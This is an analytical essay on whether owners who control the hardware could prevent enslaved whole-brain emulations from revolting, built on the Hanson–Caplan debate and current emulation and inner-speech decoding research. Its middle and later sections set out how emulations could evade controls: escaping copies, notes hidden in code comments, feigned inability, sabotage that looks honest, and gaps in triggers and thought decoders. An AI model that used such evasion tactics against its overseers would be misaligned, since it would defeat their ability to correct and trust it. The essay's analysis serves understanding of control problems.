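# Owners' control over whole-brain emulations, and whether it would make revolt impossible

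## The claim that hardware control makes revolt impossible

A whole-brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is a computer model of one person's scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that person, the original, would. Its owner is whoever has full legal or practical control of the computer it runs on. No human emulation exists, but an owner could pause, copy, listen to, alter or delete one, and some people conclude from this that enslaved emulations could never revolt. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", has written about a world with emulations since 1994, and the dispute over revolt grew out of his work.

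### What an emulation is and how one would be made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows the distinction Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008 between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation gives them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a memory. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for revolt because a faithful emulation of a person who hates taking orders will hate them too, for that person's reasons, and will be about as good at hiding it.

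Making a whole-brain emulation would take a scan, a model of each type of cell, and a computer large enough to run the emulation. For the scan, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software then traces every nerve fibre through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The cell models are rules for how each type of neuron changes state when signals reach it. The wiring alone does not determine the numbers in those rules, so researchers also need recordings of activity in living brains.

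*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares uploading a brain to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port the program without understanding what it does. Similarly, someone with good models of small brain units could rebuild a whole brain without knowing how it is organised above that level.

Once a mind runs this way, its complete state at any moment is a set of stored numbers. If the hardware lets the owner read and write that state, the owner can save a snapshot and restart the emulation from it after a breakdown. The owner can also move the emulation by sending a snapshot over a communication line, or write the snapshot into a second computer to create a second mind, identical to the first until their experiences differ. The emulation's speed also depends on the hardware. A computer that simulates one second of brain activity in a thousandth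 of a second gives the emulation 1,000 days of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) in each calendar day.

### How far the technology has come by late 2026

Complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is of similar size, 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

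In emulating a brain, mapping the wiring is easier than working out what each connection does. No team has simultaneously recorded single spikes, the pulses neurons use to signal, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess much of what each connection does.

The best-known published model of a whole brain is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024, using a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. Every neuron has the same settings, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The strength of a connection is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a single constant for the entire brain, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign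 for inhibition. The team found the constant by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a living fly. The team also tested the model's predictions on live flies and confirmed some but not others, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

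Company claims have gone well beyond this. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. The engineers connected the 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body. A few output neurons steer movement routines that other software had learned by imitating real flies, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron acts on the body. The system largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

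About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a preprint (a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed) on a project they had begun the previous December. They had trained a model built on a worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly body, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A virtual fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain controls it. Shiu told the magazine that Eon's model was not a full copy of a fly. The model's internal activity would provide better evidence, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes work on brain emulation, wants tests of whether that activity reproduces known biological patterns. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two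 years; it has no result yet. The 2025 survey, which Shiu co-wrote, discloses that he holds equity in Eon.

Mapping has advanced since then. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, 166,000 neurons in all. Enthusiasts soon used the map to "play" video games, mostly by training other software on top of it, and Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". In November Stanford researchers announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes as a model to be trained on data that scientists will collect over five years. Training a model on pooled data differs from scanning and rebuilding one person's brain, which the Allen Institute,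 in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, expects to be a few decades away.

Nobody has tested any form of control on an emulated person, so claims about control have to rest on argument and analogy. We can still infer something about an owner's eventual workers from the gaps in today's models. Hanson expected that a model that was not quite good enough, one that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or try to kill itself. An emulation fit for work would need properly functioning learning and moods, which a person also needs to hold on to a grievance.

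### How the question arose in 2016

In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. That June the economist Bryan Caplan attacked it in a post on Econlib, asking among other things why employers would not copy the most obedient, "robot-like" people and drive them with threats. Hanson replied within six weeks in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He reviewed the economics of slavery and concluded that total control suits few complex jobs. He also read Caplan as predicting that all emulations would be slaves without human personalities. Caplan answered that he would only say a large majority were likely to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

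In a short comment on Hanson's review, a reader asked about control of the hardware, "This would make revolt impossible, no?"

The reader's suggestion is stronger than anything in Caplan's posts. Caplan saw "little reason to fear organized rebellion" because owners would select for docility. This is a judgement about the risk of one kind of revolt, and it depends on the workers' character. The reader suggests that whoever holds the computer can prevent a revolt, whatever the emulations want.

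### The argument in premises

The comment is two sentences long and gives no reasons. A fair reconstruction of the argument behind it would be:

1. The owner can see everything: what each emulation does and says, and what it thinks.
2. The owner can stop everything: halt, slow or delete any emulation before its act takes effect.
3. The owner can change the mind: put back an earlier snapshot, or edit the model until the wish to resist is gone.
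4. The owner stays in sole command of the computer, so that nobody else, the emulations included, can use these powers or block them.
5. Therefore enslaved emulations cannot revolt.

The first three premises all depend on the fourth. The second also depends on the first, because an off switch, meaning any way to halt or delete an emulation without its consent, helps only an owner who knows when to use it. The third could in principle work without the first two, since an owner who had removed the emulations' every wish to resist would have no reason to watch or halt them.

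The argument depends heavily on what "see" means in the first premise. The owner has access to the state of every simulated neuron, but may not be able to tell from it what the emulation is planning. Hanson's comparison with porting counts against the argument here, because emulation is attractive for requiring so little understanding of the brain. An owner who used emulation to avoid needing that understanding could hold a complete record of a mind and be unable to read it. The owner could still copy, store or halt the emulation, but would need to understand the brain to find a plot in the record or to remove a grievance without damaging the skills around it.

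Tom West, a commenter on Caplan's June post, could not imagine anyone achieving emulation without first learning vastly more about how every component of the brain works, and he added that researchers would then have endless emulations to experiment on. Hanson had replied to an earlier version of this idea, a proposal to keep the intellect and remove self-awareness, that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working. West's second point seems the stronger. Even if the first owners could not read or edit minds, they would have unusually good means of learning how, and the first and third premises could become more nearly true over time. Whether the premises hold therefore depends on the date and on the effort put into research, and owning the computer is not enough to make them true.

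The fourth premise is easy to accept without noticing, because the word "owner" suggests one person at a console. In the same thread, Hanson warned that controlling emulations would not always be easy, citing how much "control" shareholders have over public companies today. A large owner would be an organisation whose engineers and managers hold the passwords, and some of those managers might be emulations themselves.

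### An example firm

Suppose a firm runs 1,000,000 emulations, 10,000 copies of each of 100 originals, at 1,000 times human speed. Each emulation experiences about two years and nine months per calendar day, and the workforce as a whole experiences some 2.7 million years. Each emulation has nearly seventeen minutes to act in the second a human supervisor takes to press a button, and eleven months while she sleeps for eight hours.

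Peter McCluskey made a similar calculation in a comment on Caplan's July post. He wrote that an owner who checked in once a day would be in much the same position as owners were with sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a setting where slavery is not known to have worked well. This is an argument against relying on human watchers. Software or other emulations could monitor the workers at the workers' own speed, though they would cost money and have their own reliability problems.

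The firm is an example for calculation, not a forecast. In the online summary of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need roughly 10 exaFLOP/s (10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. If the computing load rises in proportion to speed, each of the firm's workers would need 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, and the whole workforce would need 10<sup>28</sup>.

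### Four forms of revolt

Revolt means refusal to work, sabotage, escape, or a collective uprising against the owners. Each requires the emulation to do something different, and the owner loses at a different point in each.

| Form | In the example firm | When it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An emulation stops, slows down, or pretends that a task is beyond it | When the owner loses the work |
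| Sabotage | An emulation does the task but plants a flaw in the software or the accounts | When someone relies on the faulty work |
| Escape | A running copy, or a snapshot, reaches a computer outside the owner's command | When that copy can run there |
| Collective rising | Many emulations act together to seize the controls or to force terms | When the controls change hands or the owner gives way |

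An off switch is least effective against refusal, because a halted emulation does no work either. The owner can try a rollback, which replaces the emulation with an earlier snapshot that has no memory of anything since. But the same mind will then face the same orders, and it may well refuse again unless its situation has changed.

Unlike a human prisoner, an emulation can escape without going anywhere. A copy can get out while the instance inside the firm carries on working, perhaps without knowing. If the owner then halts all million workers, the copy outside keeps running, so the owner has to keep any copy from getting out.

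Copying also changes what a revolt would involve. The 10,000 copies of one original share every memory up to the moment of copying, including any grudge. If one copy is disposed to rebel, the rest are too, except where their experiences since copying have made them differ. This similarity helps conspirators guess one another's thoughts, but it also helps the owner, who has 100 personalities to study instead of a million.

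Hanson wrote in *The Future of Slavery* that, in the world of his book, monitoring and preventing escape become easier, while jobs grow more complex and sabotage matters more. If he is right, an owner could be nearly safe from one form of revolt but badly exposed to another.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

On the strictest reading, the claim means that no emulation could ever even try to revolt. Watching and halting emulations could not ensure this, since both deal with attempts already under way. Only the third premise could, and it would have to hold for all 100 originals and every copy, however far the copies had drifted from the minds the owner first examined. A single real attempt would refute the claim, even if the owner stopped it immediately.

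A weaker reading is that emulations can attempt revolt but cannot succeed, because the owner always steps in before the damage is done. This reading depends on the first, second and fourth premises. It is more plausible for some forms of revolt than for others. An uprising may need weeks of preparation, which gives the owner time to notice it, but a refusal succeeds almost as soon as it is attempted.

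The speed of emulations also counts against this reading. Caplan's June post considered a different risk, that free and powerful emulations of the kind Hanson describes would one day seize humanity's property. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations in the year. In the example firm, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, or forty generations of twenty-five years, so the same 0.5% compounds to 18%. The 0.5% is an illustration, and Caplan expected docile emulations that would pose no serious threat. The calculation also assumes that each generation's chance is independent of the last, although controls that have held for thirty generations perhaps deserve some trust. Even so, making revolt very unlikely in any given subjective year does not necessarily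 make it unlikely within a calendar year.

On the weakest reading of the claim, emulations could revolt and might occasionally succeed, but any emulation that weighed the odds would do better to obey. This is at least as much a claim about motives as about hardware, because it depends on what the emulation has to lose, how likely it thinks detection is, and whether it cares only for itself. An emulation that expects to be deleted soon risks little by refusing to obey. One that would gladly die for its other copies would count their gains as well as its own. People also sometimes resist out of anger or pride when they know they will lose more than they gain, and a faithful emulation of such a person could do the same.

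## Stopping, slowing, restoring and deleting an emulation

An owner who cannot read or edit an emulation's mind can still pause it, change its speed, cut its inputs and outputs, save a snapshot of it, roll it back or delete it. These controls operate on the mind as a block of stored numbers, so an owner could use them as soon as the first emulation worked. They stop different kinds of revolt, and some have far greater downsides for the owner than others.

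### What each control does

When the owner pauses an emulation, the computer stops updating the model, and no time passes for the emulation until the computer resumes. A pause interrupts any sabotage, escape or rising still in progress on the firm's machines, and it preserves the suspect's state for the owner to examine. Pausing one worker barely affects the firm's output. But if the example firm pauses all its million workers, who run at 1,000 times human speed, it loses about 114,000 years of subjective time per hour, whether or not the alarm was real. The owner will therefore want good evidence before halting the whole firm, and the workers keep running while the owner collects it.

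Slowing the workers gives human supervisors more time to notice an escape or a revolt, but it does nothing to prevent refusal. It may also cost less than expected. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. A thousand emulations at human speed would then cost about as much to run as one at 1,000 times human speed, and would do about as much work in total. But each of the thousand needs its own memory and supervision. A job whose steps must be done in order, such as writing one large program, would also take a thousand times as long, and a rival with fast workers would finish first.

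An emulation reaches the world only through channels that the owner's computer provides. Cutting the outgoing channels prevents escape and stops sabotage from reaching anyone, and cutting the links between workers makes a revolt very hard to organise. But the owner needs some outgoing channel to receive the work, and total isolation would damage the worker. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, although he thought that crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics.

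An owner would therefore narrow the channels but leave some open. *The Age of Em* describes an extreme case, a "safe" for confidential advice, in which two short-lived copies go in and a single bit comes out, enough for a yes or a no. One bit is too little to smuggle out a mind, but it can still be a lie, so sabotage remains possible. Smuggling would be slow even over a wider line. If a snapshot takes up one petabyte, the low end of the memory estimate for a human-scale model, sending it at one gigabit a second takes 93 calendar days. Compression would shorten this, as would an outside accomplice who already had an old scan of the same original and needed only the differences.

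Saved snapshots determine how much an owner loses by using the other controls, though they don't block a revolt by themselves. According to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, that is one every 0.3 seconds, or 288,000 per worker per calendar day, so an owner would probably store only the changes or delete most of the snapshots. Hanson also expects archived copies to help courts establish what an emulation knew and intended, and an owner could use them the same way to investigate sabotage.

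Rolling an emulation back to an earlier saved state erases its memory of any plot formed since. This is most useful against a revolt, because conspirators have to remember their plan. Rollback cannot undo a flaw in software that a customer already uses, or remove a copy that already runs elsewhere. The owner has to choose a state from before the plot began and roll back everyone who heard of it, since one conspirator who still remembers can tell the others again. The owner also has to check the files, because a worker who expects a rollback can hide a note to her later self in the comments of a program.

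An owner who restores an emulation to an earlier state mainly loses what it has learned since. James Oswald, a commenter on Caplan's June post on Econlib, suggested switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching the chef off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, was more optimistic about fresh starts. He proposed saving each worker in its most productive state, starting a copy from there for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour.

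Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies adapt to different tasks, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy that specialized in it. This objection seems right for work that takes years to master, but much less important for piecework. An owner could roll back a team of form-checkers every evening and lose little, but rolling back the engineers who maintain a large program would mean retraining them every morning.

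A paused emulation cannot act, so deleting it prevents little more. Deletion does free storage and ensure that nobody restarts that copy. An owner with a recent snapshot loses only what the worker has learned since the last save, and can start a replacement at once. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concludes that deleting an emulated brain seems at worst like property damage if other copies exist.

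Replacing an emulation that refuses to work may not solve the problem, however, since the restored copy can refuse too. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about whom to upload first, also raises the question of whether it would be right to terminate an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the value of the project.

### The off switch as a threat

An owner can use the off switch to stop trouble after noticing it, but can also threaten in advance to delete any emulation that resists. If the threat works, nobody has to react in time, because the emulation never tries to resist. Caplan thought fear of death would motivate emulations, and pointed out that even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb on time.

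Those scientists had no backups. Suppose the owner has a snapshot of a worker from last night, deletes her at noon, and starts the snapshot in her place. If she believes that she survives as long as someone with her memories and character carries on, she would see the deletion as losing only a morning. In 1994 Hanson compared this to being too drunk at a party to remember it afterward. A worker with this belief might gladly risk losing a morning for a small chance of freedom.

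The owner cannot easily make the threat of deletion worse without also making it more expensive. If the owner keeps a snapshot, both the owner and this worker lose only the time since the last save, which is at most five minutes if the owner saves every five minutes. To frighten her, the owner would have to threaten to destroy her snapshots too, and perhaps every other copy of the same original. In the example firm, that would mean losing 10,000 workers and all their training. An owner might do this once to warn the other 99 originals, but it is an expensive way to punish one offender.

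Shulman cites a 2009 survey that bears on how many people would take deletion so lightly. It asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the question was about a successor, not a copy who already exists alongside the person. The issue also arises in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains for possible revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports an argument that identity consists primarily in memories, so deleting a branch could be permissible in some contexts if the memories persist.

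One respondent to the biostasis survey said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would keep expressing enthusiasm. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of someone who dreads deletion would dread it too, so an owner could learn a lot about an emulation's fears by asking the original. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence about fear, since a philosopher who is certain that she would survive the machine might still panic when about to enter it.

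There is a further difficulty for the owner, and I think it is the most serious one for this kind of threat.

Shulman's short-task copies and the "spurs" in Hanson's book exist for an hour or a day before deletion, and Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that most emulations would be of this kind. A firm that runs on such copies needs workers who accept deletion calmly, and Hanson expected competition to favour them. Threatening to delete such workers has little effect, however. The threat works on workers who fear deletion, but every scheduled deletion gives them a reason to escape, and Shulman observed that workers who care about their own survival "would prefer to escape". An owner can avoid this trade-off by keeping workers running for years, but gives up the savings from short-lived copies.

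The threat of deletion can also fail to deter an emulation that is loyal to others. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are this willing to sacrifice themselves. Deleting members one at a time would not deter such a group while it still had a chance of achieving its aims.

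The other threat Caplan raised was pain, which does not depend on what a worker believes about survival. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour.

### Supervision at human speed

An owner can use the off switch to prevent a revolt only after someone has noticed the trouble. If a supervisor takes one minute to read an alarm, decide and press the button, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed each experience about 17 hours. The firm's million workers together experience some 1,900 years in that minute. If the supervisor calls an hour's meeting first, each worker has nearly six weeks. An owner who inspects once a day leaves each worker 2.7 subjective years between inspections.

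In an August 2016 comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey compared emulated workers with sailors on long voyages. The comparison depends on how much subjective time passes between daily checks, which he put at three or four years for ordinary workers and millennia for top managers. The figure for managers implies that they run at several hundred thousand times human speed. McCluskey was disputing Caplan's claim that employers would have excellent information about their workers' true abilities. His objection also applies to revolt, because an owner who does not know what a worker can do cannot tell when the worker is holding back. McCluskey also expected a company under substantial human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion.

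The comparison with a shipowner works better for the interval than for the owner's powers. An emulation's owner can stop it and go back to look at what it did, which a shipowner ashore could not do with a voyage. But shipowners had a captain on board, who lived at the same pace as the crew, and an owner of emulations could similarly appoint emulated overseers. Shulman sketches a team of emulated inspectors for enforcing treaties, in which each member can raise the alarm independently. Appointing overseers solves the problem of speed, but the owner then has to trust them.

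Another option is to make stopping the default. The owner could run the workers for ten calendar minutes, about a week of their time, then pause them all and inspect them before they continue. The pause would happen even if nobody had noticed trouble. But if each inspection took an hour, the workers would run only one-seventh of the time, and the inspectors would have an hour to review some 19,000 years of combined activity.

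### Small risks over many generations

Caplan's figure of around 40% covers a longer timescale of a hundred generations. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance that none of them does is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one does is about 39%. In a follow-up post on Econlib (2016), he limited the argument to emulations with human-like psychology and added that the risk would probably rise over time, because within a few generations they would develop a separate identity and social network.

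Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" for humans and few guarantees. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, but neither figure comes from data.

Caplan was writing about free emulations. The calculation applies to enslaved ones only if a single success is lasting and opportunities arise at the emulations' pace. An escape or a revolt that takes over the controls could have lasting effects, but an owner can stay in business despite many refusals. Emulations that run faster can also plan faster, but a plot that depends on a careless technician or a new network cable has to wait for one to arrive, and running faster doesn't make that happen sooner.

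The emulations must also have something like generations, in which grievances and plans can build up. George, another commenter on Caplan's June post, argued that because killing and copying emulations would be so easy, they could never form a culture of their own and would have only that of their originals. Routine resetting would also prevent a separate culture from forming. George added that the originals' culture could itself be a problem, for example if one of them was a conscientious objector.

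The 18% a year for the example firm assumes that the risks from different generations are fully independent. At the other extreme, suppose the controls either have a fatal gap, which the first generation will find, or have none. Then the risk for the whole year is still 0.5%. The real figure is probably in between, since new generations bring new ideas but face many of the same controls. With full independence, the risk per generation would have to be less than about one in 4,000 to keep the yearly risk below 1%.

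Enslavement could raise or lower the starting figure. Slaves would have less property and less freedom to organise than the emulations Caplan had in mind, but more reason to revolt. Hanson argued in 1994 that groups integrated into a society rarely try to take it over, while slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. He thought treating uploads as property might be especially unwise.

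### Automatic triggers

An owner can use software to halt an emulation automatically. If the software acts within a millisecond, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has one subjective second before it is halted. The software could halt any emulation that opens an unapproved connection, sends too much data or tries to change the control software. This copes well with an emulation's speed when the owner can describe the forbidden act exactly, and many steps in an escape or a seizure of the controls can be described that way.

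Triggers also make mistakes, which add up quickly in a fast workforce. Suppose a trigger wrongly halts a worker once in ten subjective years. The firm's workers live through about 2.7 million years per calendar day, so it would halt some 270,000 innocent workers a day, or about three a second. No human could review them. The owner would have to let software decide whom to restart, give the job to emulated overseers, or loosen the trigger and miss more real offences. Meanwhile, the workers would have years to learn what sets off the trigger, and rolling back a halted worker would not erase her colleagues' memories of what they saw.

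The more basic limit is that a trigger detects only what someone set it to detect, so it can miss sabotage that differs from honest work only in its motive. A worker who pretends that a task is beyond her breaks no rule that software can easily check. The same is true of an accountant who deliberately chooses a rounding method that will lose the firm money next year, if an honest accountant might choose the same method.

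## Listening to emulations and reading their thoughts

A deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one, so an owner who wants to tell them apart has to find out what the emulation was thinking. The owner could try this at three levels. The first is to record what the emulation hears and says. The second is to decode the words she says silently to herself, using the simulated activity of the brain areas for hearing, speech and movement. Auditory monitoring includes both of these. At the third and deepest level, the owner would infer an intention that she never put into words.

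### Recording speech

An emulation hears and speaks through software, which turns sound into signals for her simulated auditory nerve and turns the signals to her simulated vocal muscles into a voice. Every word she hears or says therefore passes through the owner's computer, and the owner can save it without knowing how the brain works. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to save audio-visual recordings of their lives anyway.

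Storing the recordings as text would take little memory. If each worker in the example firm speaks 10,000 words per subjective day, the million workers together speak ten trillion words per calendar day. At six bytes a word, that is 60 terabytes, or about 6% of the memory one emulation needs on the low estimate of one petabyte.

Listening takes far more work. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 76,000 years to get through one day's transcripts. Emulated listeners who ran at the workers' speed and read for ten hours a day could each cover about 15 workers, so the firm would need about 67,000 of them. Software could search the transcripts first and pass on only the suspicious passages, but the listeners would miss any plot that the software failed to recognise. Hanson also suggests that police could use short-lived copies that study private information and report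 only violations of the law. An owner could delete each listener after one shift, before she got to know the workers, though the listeners' loyalty would still be a problem.

Recordings help most against a collective revolt, because many workers have to agree on a plan. The owner can also use them to find everyone who heard of a plot, which makes rollback more useful. Recordings help least against a worker who sabotages her own task, because she doesn't need to say anything.

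### Measurement and interpretation

To read thoughts from a living brain, scientists have to get a good signal and then work out what it means. Emulation removes the first problem. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through the scalp, blurs the activity of huge numbers of neurons. According to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026), nobody has established whether the modest accuracy of inner-speech decoders comes from the decoders or from a limit in the signal. Electrodes inside the brain give a clearer signal, but from very few places. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025), no participant had more than 384 electrodes. An emulation's owner could read every simulated neuron, without the noise and drift that affect implants, and could replay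 the same moment from a snapshot any number of times.

Owners would still have to interpret an emulation's brain activity. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, the ethicist Ienca (2026) describes every decoder as a "model-mediated hypothesis about meaning". A decoder learns from many examples of brain activity paired with known words or images, then picks the most probable content for new activity. To build one, an owner needs examples whose content is already known.

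Ordinary work would supply plenty of these for speech, because whenever a worker speaks, the owner gets both the words and a complete record of the brain activity behind them. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on people's attempts to speak could also decode their inner speech better than chance. Each original's 10,000 copies start with identical brains, so the owner could begin with 100 decoders, one per original, and adjust them as the copies diverged.

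Examples of an intention to revolt would be much harder to find. The owner would need recordings of workers known to be plotting, and the most skilful plotters would not have been caught.

### Inner speech in living people

None of the four people in the experiments by Kunz and colleagues could speak intelligibly to strangers. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and one had had a stroke. Surgeons had implanted small grids of electrodes in their motor cortex, the brain region that sends commands to the muscles. In the first test, participants either tried to say one of seven short words or only imagined saying it, so a random guess would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, the decoder identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. In general, the brain activity for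 imagining a word resembled a weaker version of the activity for trying to say it.

Three participants then imagined whole sentences at their own pace while a computer decoded them in real time. The decoder estimated the speech sounds, and a language model turned these into likely words. The team measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct sentence. They also tested thoughts that nobody had asked the participants to put into words.

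| Task | Did the instructions ask for inner speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine saying a sentence, 50-word vocabulary | Yes | Word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33% in three participants |
| Imagine saying a sentence, 125,000-word vocabulary | Yes | Word error rates from 26% to 54% in two participants |
| Remember a sequence of three arrows | No | Better than chance for every position in one participant, with a weaker effect in a second |
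| Remember a drawing of three connected moves | No | No better than chance in one participant |
| Count shapes of one kind and colour | No | Decoded numbers tended to rise during the count in two participants |
| Think about a prompt, such as a favourite film quotation | No | Mostly gibberish, with occasional plausible phrases |
| Think of a password phrase | Yes | 98.75% accuracy in one participant |

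The arrows and the drawing both required the participant to remember three hand movements. The team expected her to remember the arrows as words, such as "up, right, up", and the drawing as a picture. They then asked her to remember arrows both ways. She recalled every sequence correctly either way, but the sequence was easier to decode from her speech area when she used words.

In the counting task, a language model that gave higher probability to numbers in order could have produced a rising count by itself, so the team used one that treated each number separately. An owner would need to be just as careful, because a model of likely sentences can turn a vague signal into a fluent sentence that the worker never thought, or replace an unusual phrase with a common one.

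Scientists disagree about why free thought came out as gibberish. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, told The New York Times (2025) that much spontaneous thought is "just not well-formed linguistic sentences". Christian Herff of Maastricht University thought the counting result suggested instead that some people do think in words. Erin Kunz told the newspaper that her team had since improved the decoder's accuracy and speed, in work not yet published. If the team missed sentences that were there, more electrodes would help, and an emulation's owner would in effect have one on every neuron. But if Fedorenko is right, there is often no sentence to decode. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* even defines inner speech as thinking in pure meanings, as opposed to imagining speech or silently rehearsing words.

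Decoders work much better when people try to speak. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that an implant in one man with ALS reached 97.5% word accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary over more than eight months. One participant in the inner-speech study used such a decoder almost every day, and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes software that kept recalibrating it as his neural signals shifted. An emulation would have no implants to shift, but she would keep learning, so her owner would probably need to update the decoders too.

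### Results from 2026

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) takes it as settled that scientists can decode inner speech from brain recordings, and examines whether EEG is good enough to be useful. Later experiments suggest ways an owner could train a decoder. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026), researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They trained a decoder only on words that people heard, and separately learned how activity for imagined words corresponds to activity for heard ones. Combining the two, they identified imagined words at better than chance in people whose data they hadn't used in training. This method would suit an owner well, because an owner has a perfect record of everything a worker hears.

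The brain areas an owner would need to monitor depend on the kind of inner speech. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by several employees of the company Uploading Inc, distinguishes imagining the movements of speech from imagining the sound of a voice. It also describes a 2026 finding that imagined speech and listening overlap mainly in general language regions, and less in the nearby auditory cortex. An owner who monitored only the simulated auditory cortex would therefore miss much of an emulation's inner speech.

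Speaking more quietly in one's head might hide a thought from an implant. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in a scanner to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the inner voice was louder. But quiet thoughts would give an emulation much less protection, because a weak signal is mainly a problem when there is noise to hide it, and an emulation's activity could be read with far less noise.

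Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports Neuralink's claim that its implant spoke a patient's imagined words aloud in a voice based on recordings from before the patient's illness. Peer-reviewed data are still to come.

### Intentions without words

An owner would have to look beyond the speech areas to find an intention that a worker has not put into words. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, describe language production as a series of stages, from concepts in a network spread across the cortex to commands to the tongue, lips and larynx. A bilingual person's concept of a woman stays much the same in English and Chinese, but the movements needed to say the word differ. Most decoders use the movement stage, which scientists understand better. A decoder of concepts recovers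 only the gist of a thought, but it may work even when the person does not intend to speak.

Sankaran and Chiong point out that a decoder that reads concepts may also pick them up while a person watches a film or listens to someone talk. A worker who hears a colleague complain about the owner, or reads a novel about a mutiny, could therefore look like a rebel. The owner could check sound recordings to find out what the worker had just heard, but these would not help with a worker who imagines a revolt and decides against it.

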